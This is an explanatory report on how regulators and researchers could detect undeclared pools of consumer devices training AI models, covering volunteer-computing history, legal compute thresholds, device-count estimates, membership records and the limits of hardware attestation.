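# Detecting undeclared pooled compute across consumer devices

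## What a pool of consumer devices is and how large it must be to matter

Home computers, gaming graphics cards and phones sit idle for much of the day, and software can join them over the internet into one large computation. Since the 1990s, scientists have run computations on devices whose owners donate spare capacity, a practice called *volunteer computing*. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which looks for very large prime numbers, started in 1996. SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for alien signals, followed in 1999, and Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, in October 2000. Each drew several hundred thousand people. In recent years, start-ups and researchers have used similar methods to run and train AI models.

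Most of these projects advertise themselves because they need recruits. But someone could use the same techniques without advertising, which matters for how governments oversee AI. Many proposals for monitoring AI rest on the assumption that training a powerful model takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) points out that if thousands of scattered computers could do the same job, regulators who watch only large data centres would miss the training.

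A *pool* is a set of many separately owned devices that do parts of one computation over the internet. Its *coordinator* is the person, server or protocol that hands out the work and collects the results. In BOINC, the open-source software behind most volunteer projects, each project runs a server that acts as the coordinator. As Anderson (2018) describes in *BOINC*, the owner installs a client program, which contacts the server, downloads a job with its input files, runs the job at the lowest priority so that the owner barely notices, uploads the output and asks for more. The client opens every connection, so it works behind an ordinary home firewall. A coordinator can be much smaller than its pool. Anderson put the cost of a typical project at around $100,000 a year, for a few servers and a part-time administrator.

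The coordinator does not have to be an organisation either. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that unvetted participants trained together over the internet. A blockchain held the register of participants, and a validator program scored each contribution and picked the ones to merge into the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves the word "decentralised" for training with no central coordinator, and notes that no protocol had fully reached that state. A wider definition is more practical for anyone searching for pools. *Decentralised training* is the training of one AI model on separately owned machines linked by ordinary internet connections, whoever or whatever coordinates them. Covenant-72B fits this definition even though a named company, Covenant AI, was behind it and all participants exchanged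 their updates through storage at a single commercial provider.

### Undeclared to whom

A pool is *undeclared* when nobody has disclosed it to someone entitled to know, such as the owner of a device, the operator of a network or a regulator. A pool can be disclosed to one of them and not to another. An employee who installs BOINC on an office computer joins a project that publishes its purpose on its website, but the employer, who owns the computer and the network, may not know about it.

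How large a pool must be to matter depends on who is concerned about it. A device's owner pays for the electricity and bears the risk of running a stranger's program, so even one device matters. An employer or a university can reasonably ask what runs on its network, and will care about a handful of machines. A regulator's claim depends on what the law makes reportable, and that depends almost entirely on the pool's size.

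*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" in a related sense, to mean self-reported. It separates two tasks for an inspector, checking that the declared uses of AI chips are what their owners claim and checking that no undeclared uses exist. The second task includes making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large, decentralised collections of AI chips. The paper is about thousands of high-end chips running for months, so a pool of gaming cards is only marginally within its scope. The distinction still applies, because verifying a declaration requires different evidence from finding something that nobody declared.

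### Four kinds of pool

In an *open pool*, the coordinator recruits publicly and states what the pool computes. Folding@home and the Petals network are examples. The Petals page *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* invites anyone with a consumer graphics card to load part of a large language model and join the people who serve the other parts. The page also links to a public view of the network's status.

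Members of a *hidden-purpose pool* join knowingly, but nobody tells them what the work is for. Commercial rental of gaming cards comes closest to this. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, from September 2026, describes two young companies, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, that want to pay owners for running customers' AI models, and an established platform, Salad, that lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics cards active each day. Such a marketplace would be a hidden-purpose pool if its operator kept the customers' purposes from the owners. The two start-ups isolate each job from the rest of the owner's machine, which protects the owner's files but does not by itself reveal the job's purpose.

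A *concealed pool* is one whose members know about it and hide it from outsiders. For example, a few thousand owners of gaming cards might agree in a private forum to train a model that the law would require them to report, and then report nothing. Everyone in such a pool has a reason to keep quiet, which separates it from an *unwitting pool*, where the devices' owners do not know their machines take part because the software came bundled with something else or arrived as malware. In April 2013, for instance, the client software of ESEA, an American video-game league, mined bitcoin on the graphics cards of thousands of subscribers without their knowledge. Subscribers noticed, and the company settled with New Jersey's attorney general later that year.

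A pool can also change from one kind to another without any visible sign. By default, a BOINC client downloads both its program and its data from the project's server. Some projects publish their source code and let volunteers build the program themselves. Volunteers who don't do this rely on the coordinator's word about what they are running, so a coordinator could quickly turn an open pool into a hidden-purpose pool by swapping the work.

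### Training compute and the legal thresholds

AI regulators usually measure size by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training compute for most language models is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Legislators like the measure because developers can calculate it before training starts and because, very roughly, more compute has meant more capable models.

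The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, including testing for what the Act calls systemic risk. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one training run into smaller workloads at several cloud companies so that none of them sees anything large. Spreading a run over many homes makes it hard to see in the same way, but it does not lower the legal total, which includes all the compute used to train the model, whichever machines supply it.

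The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. But the AI Office has to know whom to ask, so it cannot send a request to the operators of a concealed pool.

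The Commission may change the threshold, which it can do by delegated act without new legislation. The regulatory news service MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted it raised and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not yet committed to an update.

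American thresholds are ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. At federal level, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above the same threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It separately required reports on large computing clusters, but defined these as machines in a single data centre connected by very fast links, so a pool of home devices could not have met the definition at any size.

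None of these three instruments requires a pool of home devices to declare itself as a pool. The EU and Californian duties fall on whoever develops or provides a model, and they begin only when the model is large enough. A pool that trains a smaller model, or does something other than train AI, has nothing to report under either. Below the main EU threshold, Commission guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter documentation duties. Covenant-72B is above that level. The thresholds do not determine who the provider would be if a protocol coordinated the training and no company stood behind it.

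Compute thresholds are also a poor measure of some pools, because a pool can start from a model that somebody else has trained and released, and add only the last stage of training. It may then end up with a capable model after contributing only a small part of the compute behind it. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated practice answers to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a smaller version that used consumer devices. Fourteen Macs in four countries generated the practice answers, and one data-centre chip used them to update the model. The thresholds are still the best fixed points available for judging how big a pool has to be to matter when it trains a model from scratch.

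### The scale that pools have reached

Volunteer computing shows how many devices people will lend. Anderson reported that about 700,000 devices were active in volunteer projects in 2018, with about 560,000 graphics processors (GPUs) between them. Together they averaged 93 petaFLOPS, or 9.3 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, they would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 100 days, about a twelfth of the EU threshold.

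Folding@home briefly did far better. Volunteers rushed to join in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and in April 2020 the project peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which Epoch AI notes was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Kryś and colleagues put its hardware at the peak at about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and attribute some 94% of the computing power to the GPUs. Had the project held that speed for 100 days, it would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold and roughly what developers used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3.

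That comparison overstates how useful the volunteers' machines would be for AI training. Kryś and colleagues caution against translating Folding@home's raw speed directly into AI training, because the work is so different. Most protein simulations can run for hours on one machine without data from any other, while machines training a model together have to keep combining what they have learned. So Folding@home is good evidence that a public appeal can gather hundreds of thousands of graphics cards, but weak evidence that they could train a large model.

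Decentralised training is much smaller than conventional training but is growing faster. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year for the biggest conventional training runs. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, the gap would close in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because somebody has to supply the hardware. Judging by Folding@home and investment in Bitcoin mining, it estimates that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and it thinks they are unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade.

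The frontier is the wrong comparison for a legal threshold, though, because the threshold has so far stayed fixed while the frontier moves. Multiplying the top of Epoch AI's range by 20 gives 1.2 × 10^25, so if the trend continues, decentralised training would pass the EU threshold at about the end of 2026.

Covenant-72B gives some idea of whether the trend is holding. Its developers, who described it in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind, trained 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is within Epoch AI's range for 2025 and about a twentieth of the EU threshold. The gap to Grok 4 has not narrowed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that Grok 4 took some 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times more. Covenant-72B performed respectably for its size, scoring 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of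 knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a data-centre model from 2023. Import AI judged in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned by 2026.

The run falls furthest short on speed. Lidin and colleagues' figures imply that 20 participants processed about 236 million tokens in each 21-minute round, which is roughly 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that pace, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take four years. Epoch AI had credited Templar, the network behind the run, with 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about eleven times as much. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Epoch AI's includes capacity that the run did not use.

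Hardly any of this hardware came from people's homes. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, and on average about 17 participants contributed to each round. In *Orion-100B*, a company report from the rival developer Macrocosmos, Cruz puts the price of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour and says almost no one can join on those terms. Cruz's own project cuts the model into slices so that each participant needs only one chip. But its run used 48 data-centre chips and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, and consumer machines are planned for a later stage. Epoch AI mentions a volunteer network that trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters. No published training run on consumer devices comes near 10^25 FLOP.

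### How many devices a threshold takes

A short formula turns a threshold into a number of devices:

N = C / (T × F × u × a)

Here C is the target training compute, T is the length of the run in seconds, and F is the peak speed of one device. Utilisation, u, is the share of that peak speed a device achieves while it is working. Availability, a, is the share of the time it is working.

To reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a coordinator needs 1.16 × 10^18 operations per second. The standard measure of AI hardware is the *H100-equivalent*, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, which peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. We assume each device is a strong gaming card with a third of that capacity, 3.3 × 10^14. We also assume 20% utilisation, which seems fair for homes and may even be generous,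 since Cruz reported 31% for data-centre chips on fast connections. Anderson cites studies in which desktop computers were free for volunteer work about 60% of the time and mobile devices about 40%, so we use 50% for availability. Each card then delivers an average of 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second, and N is about 35,000.

A pool of 35,000 cards is not large. Salad alone lists more cards than that as "active daily", although they vary in strength and may not be active all day. The 35,000 cards have a nominal capacity of nearly 12,000 H100s, but a data centre running its chips around the clock at 30% utilisation could do the same work with about 3,900.

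Every term in the formula is open to argument, and N changes in proportion to each. Halving the utilisation doubles the pool, and a run that lasts a year needs fewer than 10,000 cards. The type of device makes the largest difference, so a count of devices means little without it. Anderson gave 3 × 10^12 operations per second as the peak of a current home computer in 2018. That is about a hundredth of the figure assumed here for a gaming card, and at that speed the same run would take nearly four million machines. Phones at the time were in the same range. Newer phones are faster, but gaming cards are the devices to look for in a pool that trains large models.

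The formula also ignores that 35,000 cards would train a model less efficiently than one big machine. In methods for training over slow connections, each participant works alone for a while before all of them merge their results, and the merged result gets worse as the number of participants grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight reduced performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times the compute of a centralised run to match its performance. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. It would raise the 35,000 cards in the example to about 200,000.

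Even 200,000 cards is too few under the rule, because a pool that size loses more than one of 10,000. The loss grows as N^0.195, so adding cards to make up for it increases the loss further. A pool would therefore need about 440,000 cards to make up for its own losses. The table gives the corresponding sizes for the other thresholds.

| Target compute | Where the figure appears | Cards, no efficiency loss | Cards, loss at the pool's own size |
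|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines on general-purpose models; biological models in the 2023 US order | 350 | 1,450 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, systemic risk | 35,000 | 440,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53; the 2023 US order | 350,000 | 7.7 million |

The figures in the right-hand column become less reliable further down, because they extrapolate a result from eight participants to millions and assume that each card trains the whole model. A coordinator who grouped cards into teams, with one copy of the model per team, would have fewer copies to merge and would lose less from merging. A reasonable estimate for 10^25 FLOP is a pool of tens of thousands to several hundred thousand gaming cards. Folding@home once gathered a number in that range, but it had a good cause and worldwide publicity, which a concealed pool would lack. A pool that used cards without their owners' knowledge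 would need no volunteers, but that many owners of expensive graphics cards would have to fail to notice their machines running under heavy load half the time.

These figures don't account for limits on memory and bandwidth. By a common rule of thumb, a training run of 10^25 FLOP suits a model of nearly 300 billion parameters, which would take up almost 600 gigabytes before training overhead. The best gaming cards hold 24 or 32 gigabytes. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, which without compression is enough to synchronise a model of only about 600 million parameters in ten minutes. Developers have ways around both limits, but nobody has shown them working together on home hardware at this scale, so the device counts above are closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

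## What sign-up and public records reveal

A coordinator has to know which machines are available before it can assign work, so every pool keeps some kind of membership list. Open pools publish much of theirs because volunteers like to see credit for their contributions and newcomers need a way to join. These lists are the easiest evidence to get about a pool and the natural place to start, but their member counts are often wrong.

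### Joining a BOINC project

A volunteer who joins a BOINC project goes through six steps, each of which leaves a record. The table follows Anderson's description of the software in 2018.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the client | Program files and a start-up entry on the device; requests to BOINC's own server for current lists of projects and client versions | The device's owner; BOINC | No |
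| Create an account | Email address and login | The project | Only profiles, forum posts and leader boards |
| Attach the client to the account | Link between the device and the account | The project, and the account manager if there is one | No |
| Report hardware | Operating system, processors, graphics cards, memory, disk space, share of time available | The project | Depends on what the project publishes |
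| Fetch jobs | Which job went to which device, and how it ended | The project, usually until a few days after the job is over | No, but volunteers can see their own |
| Earn credit | Total and recent average credit for each device, volunteer and team | The project, and statistics sites that copy it | Yes |

An account manager is a website through which a volunteer controls several computers at once. One of them, Science United, lets volunteers choose fields of research and then picks the projects itself, so its records can show more about a volunteer's computers than any single project's records do. Job records last the shortest time, so an investigator who arrived months later would find credit totals but not the jobs that earned them.

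The credit records are the most useful to an outsider. Projects publish them as XML files, which independent statistics sites regularly collect from all projects. Each device and each volunteer has an identifier that stays the same across projects. The volunteer's identifier is derived from their email address, which the projects have, but nobody can work backwards from the identifier to the address. An outsider can therefore follow one volunteer from project to project without learning who they are.

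Credit also gives an estimate of the pool's size in operations, the unit that regulators use. One unit of credit is a day's work by a processor that performs a billion operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^13 operations. A project that grants a million units a day is running at about 10^15 FLOP/s, the peak speed of one H100, and a computation of 10^25 FLOP would appear as about 116 billion units. Projects grant credit only for validated work, so it is harder to inflate than a list of registered devices. The estimate is probably still somewhat high, because for jobs of unpredictable length BOINC starts from the hardware's peak speed and corrects only for the less efficient versions of a program. The credit files don't record what the work was for, so an outsider depends on the project's website for that information.

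### Joining an AI training pool

Pluralis, a company that trains language models over the internet, opened its first public run, Node-0, in September 2025. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards helped train a model of 7.5 billion parameters. The software splits the model into consecutive stages, and each card holds one.

Users sign up with an access token from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and an optional email address, according to Pluralis Research's installation guide, *node0*. The software then generates a private key, a secret file that serves as the machine's identity in the pool. An owner with several cards needs a separate key for each. Users of Agora, the company's current software, provide the same token and optional address, according to Pluralis' *Running Agora*. Pluralis therefore learns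 an account name but not necessarily a person's name, and anyone who wanted to know more would have to ask Hugging Face.

The *authorizer* is the server that admits machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe it in *Agora* (2026), their report on training an 8.6-billion-parameter model in May and June 2026. The authorizer can check that a machine has enough memory and bandwidth, that other members can reach it and that it runs an unmodified copy of the software. It stores each contributor's account with a list of their machines and each machine's role, stage and recent activity. This private record is the fullest the pool has of its membership. The authorizer then gives each admitted machine a signed credential that soon expires. Other members check the credential themselves and refuse connections from machines without one, so the operator can expel a machine by not renewing its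 credential.

Once admitted, the machine has to find the others. In Node-0, it first contacts a *seed node*, which Pluralis starts before the other machines as an entry point. From there it reaches the shared directory, a *distributed hash table*, which is a list of names and values split among the members so that no single server holds it all. In Agora, each machine posts an entry under the name of its stage and renews it every 30 seconds. If the machine leaves or crashes, its entry expires. The directory is therefore a good guide to which machines are present now, but it keeps no history.

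Pluralis gets the history from a *health monitor*, a program that joins the directory through the ordinary admission process, reads it at fixed intervals and saves what it finds. The monitor also compares the directory with the authorizer's records to catch machines that nobody admitted. A public dashboard shows part of the result, including the number and geographic spread of the machines, live readings from individual machines and a ranking of contributors. An outsider can therefore learn a lot about an Agora run, but mostly in the form the operator chooses to publish, whereas BOINC exports raw data that anyone can process.

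### Counting members from outside

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on the dashboard can sign up, obtain a credential and read the directory, which is roughly what the health monitor does. The simplest method is to look up the name of a stage and list the machines under it. Agora keeps a separate directory for each stage, so someone who joins with one machine may see only part of the pool. Joining also puts the researcher in the operator's database.

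A more general method is to *crawl* the network. Node-0's directory uses the Kademlia design, in which each machine has a long random number as its identifier and stores contact details for some of the others, especially those with similar numbers. When a crawler sends a machine a number, the machine returns the stored contacts whose identifiers are closest to it. The crawler starts from a seed node, requests contacts near many different numbers, repeats this with each new machine it finds, and stops when the replies list no new machines. The crawler needs no permission if the directory has no admission control.

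A crawl usually misses some machines. Two crawls allow a rough correction, which biologists also use to estimate animal populations. If the first finds n₁ machines, the second finds n₂, and m machines appear in both, the total is roughly

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With 200 machines in the first crawl, 180 in the second and 150 in both, the estimate would be 240. The formula assumes that every machine is equally easy to find and that no machines join or leave between the crawls. If many machines leave and others replace them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high, so the crawls should be close together in time.

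A crawl counts identities, and one person can run many. In a forum thread started in October 2025, *Many connections to bitproject.io nodes?* (2025), users discussed a large group of Bitcoin nodes that seemed to belong to a single operator. One participant later wrote that these made up 92% of the "good" nodes known to their crawler that signalled support for BIP 110, a proposed change to Bitcoin's rules. The thread gives no such figure for Bitcoin as a whole, but anyone who had taken the number of signalling nodes as a measure of support would have been badly wrong. A researcher can group nodes by the network they connect from, which exposes a careless operator, but participants in the thread thought that one person could plausibly spread nodes over more than ten networks.

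### Pools that keep their records on a blockchain

Some pools register or reward members through a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Covenant-72B kept its register of participants on one. Nous Research, another developer of decentralised training, says in *Democratizing AI* that it coordinates its Psyche network through the Solana blockchain and shows live statistics for each run.

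Entries in a public ledger don't expire, which makes up for the main weakness of a peer directory. Anyone can copy the ledger years later and see which keys took part and when, or what they earned if the pool pays through it. The operator can't quietly delete it. But a key doesn't identify its holder, and one person can hold many. The best chance of finding the person is usually when they trade tokens for ordinary money, since many exchanges have to identify their customers.

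A ledger may also reveal little about hardware. The roughly 17 participants in an average round of Covenant-72B used at least 136 data-centre chips, so anyone who assumed one device per key would have missed most of the pool.

### Why the counts mislead

Even an honestly run, well-documented pool has no single member count. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 contributor machines took part in their 40-day run, with 669 joins and 607 departures. Adding up the joins would count each machine about twice on average. The difference between joins and departures suggests that only about 60 contributors were still connected at the end. A list of all connected machines would also include those belonging to Pluralis. The company ran 44 machines across the stages (8 in the first, 4 in each of the five middle stages and 16 in the last), plus others that only passed data between stages and needed no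 graphics card.

A machine listed in the directory may not be contributing to training yet. A new machine usually starts with an outdated copy of its part of the model and spends 500 training steps catching up before its work affects the shared copy. At the speed of the 2026 run, that took seven or eight hours. During that time, only a tag distinguishes its directory entry from the others.

The number of members is also a poor guide to how much computing they did. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, Node-0 processed 36.6 billion tokens. The 2026 run had about a fifth as many contributors and a slightly larger model, but processed about 500 billion. Better software and a long run probably explain much of the difference. Training compute is more useful to a regulator than any count of machines, and Avraham and colleagues put the 2026 run's at 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about a three-hundredth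 of the EU threshold for systemic risk.

Counting internet addresses instead of identities can undercount devices, because all the devices in a home usually share one public address. Anderson's figures of 700,000 active devices and roughly 200,000 volunteers work out to three or four devices per person. Over a long study, counting addresses can also overcount devices, because many home addresses change from time to time and one machine can look like several.

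The worst errors come from people who register fake hardware because they expect to be paid for it. In 2024, io.net, a start-up that rents out other people's graphics cards, was about to issue a cryptocurrency token and had promised rewards to suppliers. That April its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, as The Block reported in *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Shadid called it a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Some of the fakes got through. The network had recently reported more than half a million nodes. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, io.net ran tests that cut this to 120,000 "verified" nodes, found that people had gamed that number too, and settled on about 12,000 real and active GPUs.

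io.net blocked suspect devices, issued security patches and made suppliers restart and update their software. Active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, as ABMedia reported in *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), partly because owners of genuine cards had not yet updated, so the drop exaggerates the number of fakes. All these figures come from io.net, which had an interest in presenting itself as the victim, and Protos noted that outsiders had found its numbers hard to verify.

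The company's chief strategy officer gave critics a more revealing figure in defending the network, saying that it served "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". If a compute hour means one GPU working for an hour, even 90,000 a month would keep only about 120 GPUs busy around the clock. By the estimate in the previous section, a pool needs at least 35,000 strong gaming cards to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A regulator who believed the 600,000 figure would have had reason to worry, but the 12,000 figure and this estimate of 120 are both below that minimum.

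io.net now tests its suppliers continually. Its documentation, *Proof of Work*, describes a puzzle that every device must solve each hour and that takes real computing power. A support page, *proof of work*, shows the labels that suppliers then see on their devices, such as "Verified" or "Verification Failed". A solved puzzle is good evidence that some hardware did the work. It is weaker evidence of which card did it, a question that needs proof from the hardware itself.

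Public figures sometimes measure something other than the number of contributors. CrowdGPT is a volunteer project from 2026 to train a small language model on its members' own machines. The download page for the untrained model, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, shows 712 downloads in the past month. This is not a count of contributors, because people can download a model out of curiosity or more than once, and members who downloaded it earlier are not included. The model's size, listed on the same page, is a better clue to the project's importance. The page lists 658 million parameters (the text also mentions 502 million, but the dimensions it gives add up to the higher number). By the six-times rule, the members would have to train the model on about 25 trillion tokens to reach even 10^23 FLOP, the lowest threshold in the previous section, so it is unlikely to concern a regulator however many people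 join.

### When a pool is not open

The coordinator of a hidden pool can drop the dashboard, the leader board and the credit files, but still needs a list of members. That list may sit on a private server, which researchers cannot read and investigators can read only with legal powers or the help of an insider. The coordinator must also obtain devices by recruiting their owners, paying them or infecting their machines, and each of these methods leaves records that the coordinator does not fully control.

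It is hard to recruit a large pool quietly. Anderson cites research suggesting that 5 to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part. At that rate, a concealed pool whose members each brought one card would have to approach 350,000 to 700,000 suitable owners to find 35,000, and any of them could keep the invitation or show it to someone. Even with publicity, volunteer computing shrank from about a million volunteers at its peak to about 200,000, and campaigns by Intel, HTC and Samsung brought no lasting increase. A concealed pool has a better chance of recruiting quietly if it needs only a few hundred members or can find people who each own many cards.

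Payment attracts people who don't care about the cause, which suits a hidden-purpose pool. Such a pool can recruit in public and keep ordinary customer accounts, so its size may be no secret. Public records would not show its purpose, so an investigator would look at the paying customers rather than the members. The payments are large enough to notice. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reported that earnings on Darkbloom, a network that pays Mac owners to run AI models, had dropped to $1.23 a day. Paying 35,000 owners even that much for 100 days would cost about $4.3 million. Banks, payment companies or a public blockchain would hold a record of most of these payments. A concealed pool with unpaid members avoids creating these records but has to find people who believe in the project.

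A pool that uses devices without their owners' knowledge doesn't have to recruit or pay those owners, and they never create an account. The records instead show how the software reached them, including the installer it came with, the website or update server that supplied it, and any payments to the companies that bundled it. Infected machines also have to contact a coordinator for work, which gives network operators a way to count them. Owners who notice something wrong tend to complain, as ESEA's subscribers did in 2013. Their forum posts and support requests may be the first public sign that the pool exists.

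## What device attestation can prove

A coordinator would need *attestation* to learn which card solved a puzzle like io.net's. Attestation is a signed statement from a device's hardware about what the device is or what software it runs. In *remote attestation*, someone such as a coordinator or regulator checks the statement from another machine.

### How remote attestation works

Most recent PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a small security chip or a protected part of the main processor. Windows 11 officially requires one. Attestation with a TPM takes five steps:

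1. The manufacturer gives the TPM a secret key that never leaves it and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then recognise the TPM as genuine.
2. When the PC starts, each piece of start-up software measures the next before running it. The measurement, m, is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The TPM combines it with the current value of a register, R, and hashes the result: R_new = H(R_old ‖ m). Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so its final value depends on everything the PC measured, in order.
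3. The *verifier*, the party that wants to know, sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The TPM signs the random number together with the register values. The fresh number shows that the reply is not a recording of an earlier one.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the register values with those it expects from approved software.

The last step is the hardest in practice. Every new driver or start-up program has a new hash, so the verifier has to keep its list of acceptable values up to date. An unknown value may mean tampering or just a recent update. The signature also doesn't show which machine the TPM sits in. A dishonest owner could pass the request to a different, unmodified machine, and the verifier would need other evidence to detect the switch.

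### Phones and gaming PCs

On Android phones, an app can request a verdict from Google's Play Integrity service and pass it to the developer's server. The verdict shows whether the phone is a genuine, certified Android device and whether the app is an unmodified copy of the one on Google Play. On iPhones, Apple's App Attest creates a new key in the phone's security processor for each installation of an app. Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device and a genuine copy of the app, and the app then uses the key to sign its messages. Both services work only for the developer of an app already on the phone, so a regulator can't use them to check phones in general.

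Gaming PCs matter more for a large pool because of their graphics cards. Many already have a working TPM, partly because games require it. Activision's *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released in November 2025, requires PC players to enable the TPM and Secure Boot, which checks that start-up software carries an approved signature. But on an ordinary PC, the TPM's measurements mostly cover start-up software and drivers. They leave out the programs the owner opens later and the work those programs send to the graphics card.

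### Graphics cards

Graphics processors (GPUs) offer attestation as part of *confidential computing*, in which hardware runs a program inside a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses a secret signing key into the GPU during manufacture. Before a customer releases anything confidential, such as the key that decrypts a model, a verification service compares signed reports from the GPU and the main processor with known good values. Nvidia runs one such service, and Intel offers another that checks both processors together (Intel, 2026). The check typically happens once, at start-up. In Nvidia's test with a large language model, confidential computing reduced output per GPU by 1% to 7.5%.

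Home users lack the hardware that Nvidia's confidential computing requires. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the main processor must be an Intel model with TDX or an AMD model with SEV. Both are features of server processors. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which covers one of its confidential-computing designs, lists four GPUs: the H100, the H200, the B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000. Nvidia also supports confidential computing on its newer Rubin chips and can protect a rack of 72 of them as a single unit.

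No GeForce gaming card is on the list, and as of late 2026 Nvidia offers attestation only on confidential-computing systems. A GPU's architecture does not show whether it supports attestation. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises the same Blackwell architecture that the B200 uses. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, also has a Blackwell GPU, but it does not support confidential computing, according to a reply in the developer-forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

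Nvidia might be able to offer something simpler, which is to let a GPU sign a message with its attestation key without entering confidential mode. When a forum user, mark-cooper, asked about this in *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, the answer was that it is possible in principle, but that all firmware on the GPU has to come from Nvidia. The exchange concerned GPUs that already support attestation, so it doesn't settle whether gaming cards have a usable key. Outsiders would also struggle to check such a feature. Nvidia has published no full specification of the existing system, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how it works from scattered sources.

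A pool also leaves the hardware with the people attestation is supposed to check. In October 2025, researchers including a team at Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that recovers attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors. It requires physical access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. A data centre can restrict physical access to its machines, but a pool's coordinator cannot control what members do to machines in their own homes.

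### Three claims that need different evidence

An attestation may be evidence that a real and distinct device is answering, that the device runs a particular program, or that it runs nothing else. A coordinator worried about fake members mostly needs to know that devices are real and distinct. A regulator also wants to know what the devices run, and can rule out hidden work only by showing that they run nothing else.

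| System | Real and distinct device? | Runs this program? | Runs nothing else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM in a PC | Yes for the PC's security chip, no for its graphics card | Start-up software; other programs only with special configuration | Only on a locked-down PC |
| Google Play Integrity | Genuine phone, but weak evidence that it is distinct | Yes, for one app | No |
| Apple App Attest | Genuine device, with a rough count of its recent keys | Yes, for one app | No |
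| Nvidia confidential computing | Yes | Yes, if the verifier knows the expected measurements | Only inside the protected area, at the time of the check |

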